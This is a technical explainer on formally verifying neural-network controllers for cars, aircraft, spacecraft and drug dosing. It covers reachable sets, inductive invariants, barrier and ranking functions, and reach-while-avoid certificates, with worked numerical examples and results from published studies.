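| 3 | 2.4 to 4.6 m | none |

If the target is an obstacle, the engineer has to exclude every position from which the cart may hit it, so this "may" set can safely be too large. If the target is the goal, the engineer can count only the positions from which the cart must land in it. This "must" set can safely be too small, but an oversized one could lead to a false proof of arrival.

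### Working from both ends

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) combines forward and backward analysis in a method called FaBRIC. The method divides the T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. It proves arrival if the forward set at step F lies inside the "must" set for the goal. It proves avoidance if no forward set overlaps the avoid set and the last forward set also contains no state from which the system may enter the avoid set during the remaining B steps.

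Backward steps are harder to compute because they have to search the system's whole operating range for possible predecessors, while a forward step begins with a small known set. FaBRIC first finds a rough box around the possible predecessors, then repeats the calculation within that box to get a smaller one. For the "must" sets, its most successful method samples points from the larger "may" set, keeps those that lead to the goal, and fits a box inside them. A forward calculation then checks the whole box, because sampling alone can't prove that every point in it leads to the goal. Because backward steps are harder, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues gave at least three quarters of the steps to the forward part.

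They compared FaBRIC with OvertPoly, an earlier forward method, on three systems. TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, Unicycle is a simple car, and Attitude is a rotating aircraft. These are the times for the medium-sized networks:

| System | State variables | Steps, forward + backward | Forward method alone | FaBRIC, arrival | FaBRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
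| Unicycle | 4 | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

One forward run can check both properties, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. Counting both of its runs, FaBRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis on Unicycle, depending on network size, but took about twice as long on Attitude and over seven times as long on TORA. It therefore helps with some long checks, but it isn't a general replacement for forward analysis.

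### Splitting the states instead of the network

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) applied branch and bound to the whole closed loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, puts linear bounds around the equations of motion as well as the ReLUs. When the bounds are too loose, it can split either a ReLU or the set of states at any step of the run. It also runs on graphics processors.

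They tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 competition for neural-network control systems, with the problems converted to discrete steps. In four of them the requirement is false, so the tools only computed reachable sets. The table shows the other eight. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, was the strongest competitor.

| System | State variables | Steps | Time covered | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
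|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 60 s | 12 s |
| TORA | 4 | 20 | unclear | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 562 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 10 s | 79 s | 13 s | 3,941 s |
| Attitude | 6 | 30 | 3 s | 3.5 s | no proof | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 6 s | 865 s | 265 s | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 6 s | 106 s | 7.4 s | unsupported |
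| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 5 s | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | unsupported |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements and CORA proved five. CORA was faster on the car and the navigating robot. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett think this is because CLIPPER stores sets as boxes aligned with the coordinate axes, which fit badly when a vehicle turns, while CORA uses more flexible shapes. The two navigation problems differ only in how the network was trained. Training it to resist small changes in its input made the proof 8 times as fast for CLIPPER and 36 times as fast for CORA, so engineers can make verification easier by changing how they train the network.

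On all 12 problems, CLIPPER always split sets of states rather than ReLUs. In its first pass over Unicycle, only 7 of the network's 500 ReLUs were unstable. Most of the error came from approximating the car's motion, so the worst case of 2^(kn) is a poor measure of how hard these problems are.

The proofs cover short periods, and some cover only very small sets of starting states. For Unicycle, the starting positions form a square with sides of 0.05, and the heading and speed each vary by 0.01. Covering a 10-by-10 area with the same small ranges of heading and speed would take 40,000 squares. CORA takes 13 seconds per square, so this would take about six days of computing, assuming that the other squares are equally easy to check and that the car reaches the goal from all of them.

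Larger networks remain difficult to check. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett also tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system that uses camera images. An earlier study had divided the system's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells but did not determine whether 3,868 of them were safe. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 unresolved.

### What happens between the steps

Real vehicles move continuously, and the competition also uses continuous time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 benchmarks. The organisers aim to show what current tools can do, not to rank them. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the network must keep a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. TORA must stay within set limits for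 20 seconds, and Unicycle must reach its goal within 10 seconds. Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, tells a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. It uses the previous advice to choose among nine small networks, so its memory is outside the networks.

In most of these systems, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action until the next reading. The tool immrax instead models the controller as reacting continuously. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) found in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that this difference led to conflicting results on two benchmarks, a pendulum and Attitude. Each tool's result applies only to the controller timing that the tool models.

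Converting continuous motion to steps can change the answer too. The competition uses forward Euler, which assumes that each quantity keeps changing at its present rate for the whole step. *Closing the Loop* gives TORA a step of one second, which is far too long for a cart on a spring. Suppose the cart starts at 0.65 with a velocity of −0.65. The formula puts it at 0 after one step, about −1.3 after two and about −2.7 after three, which is outside the permitted range of −2 to 2. The controller can't prevent this, because the rotating weight changes the cart's velocity by at most 0.1 per step. The requirement that CLIPPER and CORA proved is therefore false for the system as printed. The experiment presumably used a shorter step, in which case 20 steps cover less than 20 seconds.

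## How can safety at every future moment be reduced to a rule about one step?

A check that covers 50 steps gives no guarantee about step 51. Induction removes this limit. If a system starts inside a set of states, and no single step leads out of that set, the system stays inside it for as long as it runs, so a verifier has to examine only one step.

### Why one step is enough

An inductive invariant is a set I of states such that

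- every starting state is in I
- every step from a state in I leads to a state in I.

If I contains no bad states, the system satisfies G ¬bad. In any trace x₀, x₁, x₂, …, x₀ is a starting state, so it is in I. No step leaves I, so if xₜ is in I, then xₜ₊₁ is too. By induction, every state of the trace is in I, however long the trace is, so none of them is bad.

The condition on steps applies to every state in I, even those the system never reaches. A property can therefore be true throughout every run and still not be inductive. For example, if the corridor robot starts in cell 0 with the door shut, its three rules keep it out of cell 5, so "the robot is in one of cells 0 to 4" is always true. But if the robot were in cell 4 with the door open, it would see three free cells and move into cell 5. The robot never reaches that state, but the one-step check includes it and therefore fails.

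We can fix this by strengthening the property, here by adding "and the door is shut". With the door shut, the robot backs away from cell 4, and from cells 0 to 3 it gets no further than cell 4. The door stays shut because only a visit to cell 5 opens it. The stronger property is therefore inductive, and it implies the original one.

If a system never reaches a bad state, the set of all its reachable states is a suitable invariant, so one always exists. The hard part is finding one simple enough to write down and check.

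### Barrier functions

When states consist of real numbers, engineers often describe the invariant with a function B that is positive on every bad state and at most zero on every starting state. If no step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0, the states with B ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant, and B is a *barrier function*.

Continuous motion has no next step, so the condition applies to B's rate of change instead. Requiring B to be falling whenever it equals zero is enough. B changes continuously, so it could become positive only by rising through zero, which it cannot do if it is always falling there.

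### A braking car

A car approaches a stationary obstacle. Every half second, a neural network makes it brake at 5 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². We count a collision only if the gap falls below zero, so the car may stop with its bumper just touching the obstacle.

The property "the gap is at least zero" is not inductive. At 20 m/s with a gap of 1 metre, the car travels 9.4 metres in the next half second even under full braking. The property needs to be strengthened to "the gap is at least the stopping distance". The stopping distance at speed v is v²/(2 × 5), which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. The corresponding barrier function is B = v²/10 − gap.

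We can now work out which actions keep the car inside the invariant at 20 m/s:

- **Braking** always does, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. If the gap is 40 metres, half a second of braking leaves 30.625 metres at 17.5 m/s, and the stopping distance is then also 30.625 metres.
- **Holding speed** uses up 10 metres and leaves a stopping distance of 40, so it needs a gap of 50 metres.
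- **Accelerating** uses up 10 + 0.25 metres and raises the speed to 21 m/s, from which stopping takes 44.1 metres. It needs 54.35 metres.

In general, an acceleration a for a time T, followed by braking at b, needs a gap of at least

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

| Gap at 20 m/s | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.35 m or more | safe | safe | safe |
| 50 m to just under 54.35 m | safe | safe | unsafe |
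| 40 m to just under 50 m | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| under 40 m | too late | too late | too late |

The car cannot hit the obstacle between two decisions either. The gap never grows during the half second, so if it is at least zero at the end, it was at least zero throughout.

This gives a rule about the network's inputs and outputs. At 20 m/s, the network must not choose to accelerate if the gap is below 54.35 metres. In the query, P is "the speed is 20 and the gap is at least 40 but less than 54.35", and Q is "the score for accelerating is at least as high as the other two". A similar query covers holding speed. If both return UNSAT at every speed, a car that starts inside the invariant never hits the obstacle. The query can leave out gaps below 40 metres because such a car never gets that close at 20 m/s. People chose the distance bounds in the Turtlebot's collision query, but here the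 bounds follow from the proof.

The rule contains v², while most verifiers accept only linear inequalities. One workaround is to divide the speeds into narrow bands and apply the strictest limit in each band. Between 19 and 20 m/s, the network would then have to avoid accelerating whenever the gap is below 54.35 metres. At 19 m/s the true limit is 49.75 metres, so accelerating with a gap of 52 metres is safe but fails the check. Narrower bands produce fewer false alarms but require more queries.

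### Getting the rule from a machine-checked proof

Most systems are too complicated for this kind of hand calculation. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derive the rule from a proof that a computer has checked. Differential dynamic logic describes programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α, so a typical safety claim is

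start ⇒ [(control; motion)*] safe.

The star means that the system repeats the control decision and the motion any number of times. "Control" is not yet the neural network. It is a *control envelope*, a description of every action the controller may take, such as "brake, or accelerate if the gap is large enough". The method has three steps:

1. An engineer proves the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic. The proof uses an inductive invariant.
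2. An existing technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the next action.
3. A verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network's action violates that formula.

If the search returns UNSAT, the network does only what the envelope permits, so the safety proof also covers the network at every future moment.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a deliberately simple car. Its position p must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits any velocity with p + Tv > 0, and the invariant is p > 0. The network must therefore satisfy

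p > 0 ⇒ p + Tv > 0.

With T = 0.5 and p = 3, it may reverse at 5 m/s but not at 6. For a fixed T, this rule is linear, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

Realistic rules contain squares and many combinations of "and" and "or", so Teuber and colleagues built a nonlinear verifier. It encloses each curve between straight lines, divides the inputs into pieces that don't overlap, and passes each piece to a linear verifier. Any counterexample lies in a region where the ReLU network is itself linear. A solver can check that region against the original curves and discard false alarms, which makes the method complete. Dividing the inputs carefully also reduces the number of queries. For one aircraft network, a simple rewriting of the rule could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while this method produced about 19,000.

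The machine can also check the same formula as it runs and switch to a fallback controller whenever the network breaks the rule. But a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory recognised that the two controllers can interfere with each other and delay progress towards the goal. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason the team began to work on proofs about the network itself.

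### What the checks found

Teuber and colleagues first applied the method to a car following another that drives at constant speed. A network with four layers of 64 ReLUs chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where the verifier had found violations. The retrained network passed verification except at gaps below 0.08 with a relative speed between −2 and 0.1, and they suggest emergency braking as a backup in that region.

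The final check took 124 seconds and covered unlimited time. Four tools that compute reachable sets did much worse on this problem. The best of them took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, from 0.009% of the states. The example is not a realistic car, however. Its maximum braking is 100, which in metres and seconds would be ten times the acceleration of gravity. (As printed, the invariant also includes states from which full braking brings the gap to exactly zero, although the requirement is a positive gap. A strict inequality would fix this.)

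In another case study, a network steered a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. A crash would require a particular sequence of gusts, which is very rare when a simulator draws each gust at random.

Prebet and colleagues found a similar problem on a simulated motorway, where the car ahead can brake. Their proof assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car controlled by the network brakes only as hard as it is guaranteed to be able to. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the one ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the one behind at 5 m/s². The car ahead stops after 25 metres and the one behind after 40, so the gap between them must be more than 15 metres, plus an allowance for reaction time.

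The first network broke the rule in 14,917 regions of its input space. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all of which started in states where a crash was avoidable. The standard simulator rarely makes cars brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about hard braking. Prebet and colleagues trained a smaller network with frequent emergency stops, which had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from them produced thousands of crashes.

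The approach also works outside vehicles. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The rule is that the current concentration plus the peak increase from the new dose must not exceed the limit. If the limit is 20 units, the patient is at 12, and each 100 mg adds 1 unit at its peak, the network may give at most 800 mg.

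If doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, the effect of all earlier doses can only fall, so the same check is enough for every dose. Sirman and colleagues proved this in Rocq, a general-purpose theorem prover, by induction on the number of doses, and used Marabou to check the network. The total in the printed theorem counts only doses given by the controller, not any drug already in the blood. The proof rules out overdoses but not ineffective treatment. A network that always gave a tiny dose would pass, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

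### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce an early version of the table in less than three megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is used.

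*Reluplex* (2017), which also showed that verification is NP-complete, checked these networks for ten properties that people had chosen as signs of sensible behaviour. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead, the network must not report "clear of conflict", and if one is near and approaching from the left, it must advise a strong right turn. Some properties applied to a single network and others to nearly all of them, for a total of 171 checks. The verifier proved 130, found violations in 36 and timed out on 5.

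Thirty-five of the violations were of one property, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged these violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was stricter than necessary.

These networks became the standard test for verifiers, but even proving all ten properties would not establish that aircraft stay apart. An aircraft may turn as soon as the network advises it to and still not get out of the way in time. A second later, another network may advise it to turn back.

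Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the whole closed loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so that a computer could run the networks on every possible input. They worked backwards from every collision state to find the earlier states that lead to it. If this search ends without reaching a starting state, the system is safe for unlimited time, because the states the search did not reach form an inductive invariant.

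The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, where a collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. Bak and Tran replayed the cases on the original networks, without rounding, and found collisions there too. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°.

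Random simulation would probably have missed many such cases. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the same number of simulations produced an average of 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million runs.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes. In the range from 950 to 1,000, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. The safety proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, though engineers could build one.

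### Vertical advice, and how likely a collision is

Teuber and colleagues applied their method to a related set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. They took the safety rule from an existing proof about the aircraft's motion and assumed that the intruder flies level. Of the eight networks they checked, only the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. In one failure, the aircraft had been told to climb, the network then advised a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. The system switches networks whenever its advice changes, so the two that passed do not make the whole system safe.

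A worst-case check treats a one-in-a-billion collision the same as a likely one. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, wanted a more principled basis than a hand-picked list of properties. They started with a single requirement, that the aircraft never come too close, and used a probabilistic model of encounters to work out which network outputs risk violating that requirement. In the model, the intruding aircraft accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability. The pilot responds one second late and, when advised to manoeuvre, accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

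Their method divides the inputs into small cells, and a verifier finds every piece of advice the network could give in each cell. The method then works out an upper bound on the collision risk, always assuming the worst advice and the worst cell that each outcome could lead to. Suppose some advice has three outcomes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the riskiest cells they can reach have risks of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.10, the bound is

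0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.053.

If the verifier finds that other advice is possible in the same cell, the cell receives the highest of the bounds. Repeating the calculation until the values settle gives a bound for the whole encounter.

These worst cases accumulate when the cells are large. On a simplified version of the problem, the first bound on the risk was 1, which rules out nothing. Splitting the cells where the risk varied most lowered the bound to 0.0268. For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the risk is at most 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft's paths meet. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

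The 6% figure is an upper bound on the risk from the worst starting state, with a pilot who often does the opposite of what the system advises. A risk that high would be unacceptable for an average flight. The bound is most useful for comparing designs and finding dangerous states. An early run also revealed an error in how the team had generated the networks' policy.

### The price of a trusted model

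All these guarantees depend on the model of how the system moves. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the 54.35-metre rule is wrong. A car that accelerates at that gap and then brakes will hit the obstacle at 9.4 m/s (34 km/h). Engineers can instead prove the rule for the weakest braking they expect. For 4 m/s², the required gap rises to 65.4 metres, so the car has to be more cautious on dry roads too.

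The model must also match the simulator in which the network learns. Prebet and colleagues found that "brake" in the original motorway simulator only lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. They had to change the simulator's settings and train new networks before their proof could apply. Even then, a few simulated cars crashed while braking as the proof required, because the simulator calculated motion in time steps that were too long. Those crashes disappeared with shorter steps.

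Someone also has to find the invariant. KeYmaera X checked all the motorway proofs in about three minutes, but writing them takes expertise. Sirman and colleagues say their own method takes significant time, which they expect to limit its industrial use. After the network is retrained, the proof about the motion stays the same and only the network check has to run again.

An alternative is to train a second neural network as the barrier function. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) addresses the training, and *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses the check that must follow it. Training avoids having to guess a formula, but the check still needs equations of motion. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains such functions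 on recorded runs instead. Recordings cover only finitely many states, so without further assumptions they cannot prove that no step leaves the safe set.

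## How can eventual arrival be proved?

The usual proof that a robot eventually arrives uses a number that falls at every step until arrival and cannot keep falling for ever. This avoids having to list the ways the robot could fail. An inductive invariant can prove that a robot never collides, but it doesn't prove arrival, because a parked robot has one too. Excluding a list of loops doesn't prove arrival either, because the list may be incomplete. A Turtlebot that passes all three queries for turning on the spot may still drive round a square for ever, and a robot with continuous positions may fail to arrive without ever repeating a state.

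### Ranking functions

A *ranking function* for a goal is a function V that gives each state a number, never goes below some fixed value, and decreases by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 on every step from a state outside the goal.

Suppose the corridor robot instead moves forward whenever the next cell is free. Let V, the ranking function, be its distance to the desk in cells. V starts at 9, falls by 1 with every move and can't go below 0, so the robot arrives within nine moves. The original robot, which shuffles between cells 3 and 4, has no ranking function, because V would have to be lower in cell 4 than in cell 3 and also lower in cell 3 than in cell 4. Any loop outside the goal leads to the same contradiction, so a ranking function rules out all such loops, even ones nobody has identified.

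The requirement that a ranking function fall by at least a fixed amount at each step matters when states are continuous. The robot that halves the part of its distance beyond 1 metre at each step keeps getting closer but never arrives. The decreases in its distance shrink towards zero, so the distance is not a ranking function.

Control engineers have long used a related tool, the *Lyapunov function*, which Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares to stored energy. The function is lowest at a resting point and falls along every run nearby. This shows that the system converges to the resting point, though it may never reach it. For the robot above, the distance minus 1 is a Lyapunov function for a resting point 1 metre from the goal, so the robot provably converges to that point but doesn't reach the goal. If the resting point lies well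 inside the goal region, convergence implies arrival.

To check a ranking function V, a verifier searches for a state outside the goal from which one step does not lower V by at least ε. If V is itself a neural network, this query contains one copy of the controller and two copies of V, for the states before and after the step. The query's size does not depend on the length of the run.

### Arriving without passing through danger

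A robot usually has to avoid something on the way. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, define a *reach-while-avoid certificate*, which covers both requirements with one function. It has four conditions, with α greater than β and ε greater than 0:

- V is at least γ in every state
- V is at most β in every starting state
- V is at least α in every unsafe state
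- from every state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

A run starts with V at most β. At each step outside the goal, V falls by at least ε under the last condition, so it stays at most β and the condition applies again at the next step. Unsafe states have V at least α, which is more than β, so the run cannot enter one before it reaches the goal. After t steps outside the goal, V is at most β − tε. Since V can't be below γ, t is at most (β − γ)/ε, and the run must reach the goal within that many steps.

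In the corridor, V can again be the distance to the desk, and 10 for any collision. Then α = 10, β = 9, γ = 0 and ε = 1, and the limit is nine steps. With β = 1, γ = −10 and ε = 0.01, the limit would be 1,100 steps.

The controller may do anything in states where V is above β, because no run from a starting state enters them before arrival. V also acts as a barrier function until arrival.

The certificate guarantees nothing once the system reaches the goal, because no condition covers steps that begin there. In LTL, it proves ¬unsafe U goal but not G ¬unsafe. Mandal and colleagues define the task as avoiding unsafe states at all times, which follows from the certificate only if the run ends at the goal or another controller takes over there.

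### A spacecraft that has to dock

Mandal and colleagues tried several methods on a published benchmark that two of them had helped to design. A 12-kilogram spacecraft, the deputy, must dock with another, the chief, in two dimensions. The state consists of the deputy's position relative to the chief and its velocity. A neural network sets the thrust along each axis, up to 1 newton in either direction. The deputy must also obey a speed limit that is stricter near the chief:

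speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and seconds. At 10 metres, the limit is about 0.22 metres per second.

The motion itself is convenient for a verifier. In the standard approximation for two craft in nearby orbits, with a fixed time step, the next position and velocity are linear functions of the present ones and the thrust. Other parts of the benchmark were harder to express or to verify, so the team changed them:

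- **The dock** was a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres. A square with sides of 0.7 metres replaced it, because straight edges give linear constraints.
- **The speed limit** contains the lengths of two vectors, and so square roots. The team bounded each length by projecting the vector onto 400 directions.
- **The network** had two hidden layers of 256 neurons with a smooth activation function. The new one has two layers of 20 ReLUs, which cuts it from more than 67,000 weights and constants to 562.
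- **The inputs** no longer include the craft's speed and the current speed limit, which are nonlinear functions of the state.
- **Training runs** started up to 5 metres from the chief instead of 150, and had to get within 0.25 metres of it instead of 0.5.
- **The reward** for approaching the chief used a different measure of distance.

The first two changes do not weaken a proof. The square fits inside the circle, since its corners are 0.495 metres from the centre, so a craft that reaches the square has reached the original dock. The 400 directions approximate a vector's length to within about 0.003%, and the team rounded so that every state above the true limit still counts as unsafe. The other changes produce a different controller, so a proof about the new controller does not apply to the original network.

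The new reward uses the *Manhattan distance*, the sum of the distances along the two axes, which is easier to write with linear constraints. If a step changes this distance from d′ to d, the reward for the change is

2(2^(−d/5) − 2^(−d′/5)) + 2(2^(−2d) − 2^(−2d′)).

The first term gives some reward for progress several metres from the dock, while the second matters mostly in the last metre. Moving from 5 metres to 4 earns about 0.15, and moving from 1 metre to 0 earns about 1.76. This encourages the craft to go directly to the dock.

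### Checking that distance or speed falls

The distance to the chief can't serve as a ranking function because it doesn't fall at every step. A craft drifting away at 0.2 metres per second needs 2.4 seconds of full thrust to stop, and its distance grows in the meantime. Mandal and colleagues therefore used a weaker condition, which requires either the Manhattan distance or the Manhattan speed to have fallen by more than ε after k steps.

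They checked it with a query that contained k copies of the network and could start from any state in a region. This is a form of *k-induction*, which extends ordinary induction from one step at a time to k. They raised k from 1, up to 20, until the verifier Marabou returned UNSAT. Along each axis, the queries covered positions up to 25 metres from the chief and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. They began with 25 regions and divided any whose queries timed out.

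All 71 of the resulting regions passed, with k between 1 and 12. The average was 5 and the median 3. Half the regions took less than two seconds, while the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the dock were the hardest. (The condition cannot hold for a craft at rest exactly at the centre, where neither number can fall, so the regions presumably leave out the dock.)

The redesign made a large difference. For many regions, the original network had counterexamples at every k the team tried. In one counterexample, the craft started almost at rest, about half a metre from the chief along each axis. It moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps. From the same position, the new controller flew the craft almost straight to the dock.

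This result proves that the craft moves closer at some point, but not that it docks. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to fall by more than ε repeatedly, and it can't go below zero. With a starting speed of 0.4 and an ε of 0.01, for example, the speed could fall by that much fewer than 40 times. Even this conclusion holds only if the craft stays within the positions and velocities that the queries covered.

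Moving closer at some point does not guarantee arrival. Suppose a craft alternates forever between 10 metres at a speed of 0.1 and 9 metres at a speed of 0.3. Its distance falls from the first state, and its speed falls from the second, so the condition holds at every step with k = 1, but the craft never docks. A comet similarly gets closer to the Sun on its way in and slows down on its way out.

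Mandal and colleagues point out that a proof of docking needs a second condition, which they left to future work. The condition is that if the next step brings the craft closer, then after some number of steps it must be closer by more than ε. As printed, the two conditions together are still not enough, because a craft that alternates between 10 and 9 metres satisfies both. At 10 metres, the next step brings it a metre closer. At 9 metres, the next step takes it away, so the second condition doesn't apply there. A complete proof would also have to show that the craft doesn't lose all the progress it makes.

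### Why the grid produced false cycles

The team also tried dividing the state space into a finite grid. An arrow leads from cell A to cell B if the system can move from at least one state in A to a state in B. If the arrows form no cycle outside the dock and none leaves the grid, every run must eventually reach the dock.

In practice, the grid had many cycles, because an arrow from one cell to another means only that some state in the first leads to the second. Suppose one cell covers distances from 2 to 3 metres and the next covers 3 to 4. A craft at 2.95 metres may drift out to 3.05 before it turns, and another may come in from 3.5 metres to 2.8. The arrows for these two moves form a cycle, even if no craft goes back and forth.

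Arrows from a cell to itself were another problem, since a slow craft takes several steps to cross a cell. The team could ignore these arrows where one velocity component kept the same sign throughout the cell, because the craft must eventually leave. Where the velocity could be zero, they made the cells only about 0.0004 metres per second wide.

This wasn't enough. On a grid covering positions up to 10 metres and velocities up to 1.6 metres per second along each axis, Mandal and colleagues found longer and longer cycles as they made the cells smaller. Every cell also had a path out of the grid. In one false path, the craft approached the dock for three steps. The next arrow reversed its velocity along one axis, and the path led to a cell more than 8 metres away. The team suspended this approach in favour of certificates. They also failed to prove arrival using reachable sets, either forward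 from the starting states or backward from the dock.

### What the certificates proved

The strongest result for the spacecraft comes from a companion paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024). The team trained the controller together with a second network, which had two hidden layers of 30 ReLUs and served as the certificate V. Training penalised violations of the conditions at sampled states. When none remained in the sample, Marabou searched for violations elsewhere. If it found one, the team added nearby states to the sample and trained both networks again. The process ended when Marabou returned UNSAT for every query, which proved that the conditions held.

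Arrival has to be checked separately because training can't simply force a network to reach its goal. Sun and Shoukry can enforce safety during training by adjusting the weights of the last layer, but no such adjustment enforces arrival. They therefore steer training towards controllers that may reach the goal, verify the result and retrain if verification fails.

Plain certificates were hard to learn, so the companion paper introduced two improvements. The first, *filtering*, fixes V at −10 in the dock and 1.2 in unsafe states. The network then has to learn V only in the remaining states, and the condition on unsafe states holds automatically.

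The second improvement divides the journey into stages. The first controller takes the craft to the dock from starting points up to 3 metres away along each axis. The next one starts from up to 5 metres away and only has to reach a state where the first certificate is at most β, at which point the first controller takes over. Each handover moves to an earlier controller in a finite list, and each controller finishes its stage in finitely many steps, so the craft still arrives.

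The team ran five trials for each design, with a limit of 12 hours per trial. The last column gives the total time when every stage uses its fastest trial.

| Starting positions along each axis | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Filtered, in stages | Fastest time in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| up to 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – | – |
| up to 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2 stages) | 2.4 hours |
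| up to 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2 stages) | 1.6 hours |
| up to 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2 stages) | 1.8 hours |
| up to 11 m | – | – | 5 of 5 (5 stages) | 5.7 hours |

These proofs cover both docking and the speed limit, however long the run lasts. Achieving both had looked difficult in simulation. Over 4,000 simulated runs, a network with two layers of 4 neurons always obeyed the speed limit but docked in only 10% of them. Over another 4,000, a network with two layers of 8 neurons always docked but obeyed the limit in only 11%.

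The proved region is still small. It is a square reaching 11 metres along each axis, with less than 1% of the area of the original benchmark's 150-metre circle, and the craft must start at rest.

The proof also gives a very loose limit on arrival time. The team used β = 1 and ε = 0.0000001. If the lowest value of V is −10, each stage could take up to 110 million steps. At one step per second, that is about three and a half years, although in simulations most of the networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. Training aimed for a fall of 0.0001 per step, which would reduce the limit to 110,000 steps, but the verifier checked only for a fall of ε. Such a small guaranteed fall also leaves little room for error in the model, because an unmodelled push that raises V by more than ε at each step can cancel it.

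### Waiting for other people, and returning to a goal

A reach-while-avoid certificate always implies a deadline, though it may be distant. It therefore can't exist for a system that is certain to arrive but may take arbitrarily long. An example is the corridor robot that waits in cell 6 until a person leaves cell 7. Its specification is G F free ⇒ F desk, meaning it must reach the desk if cell 7 is free infinitely often.

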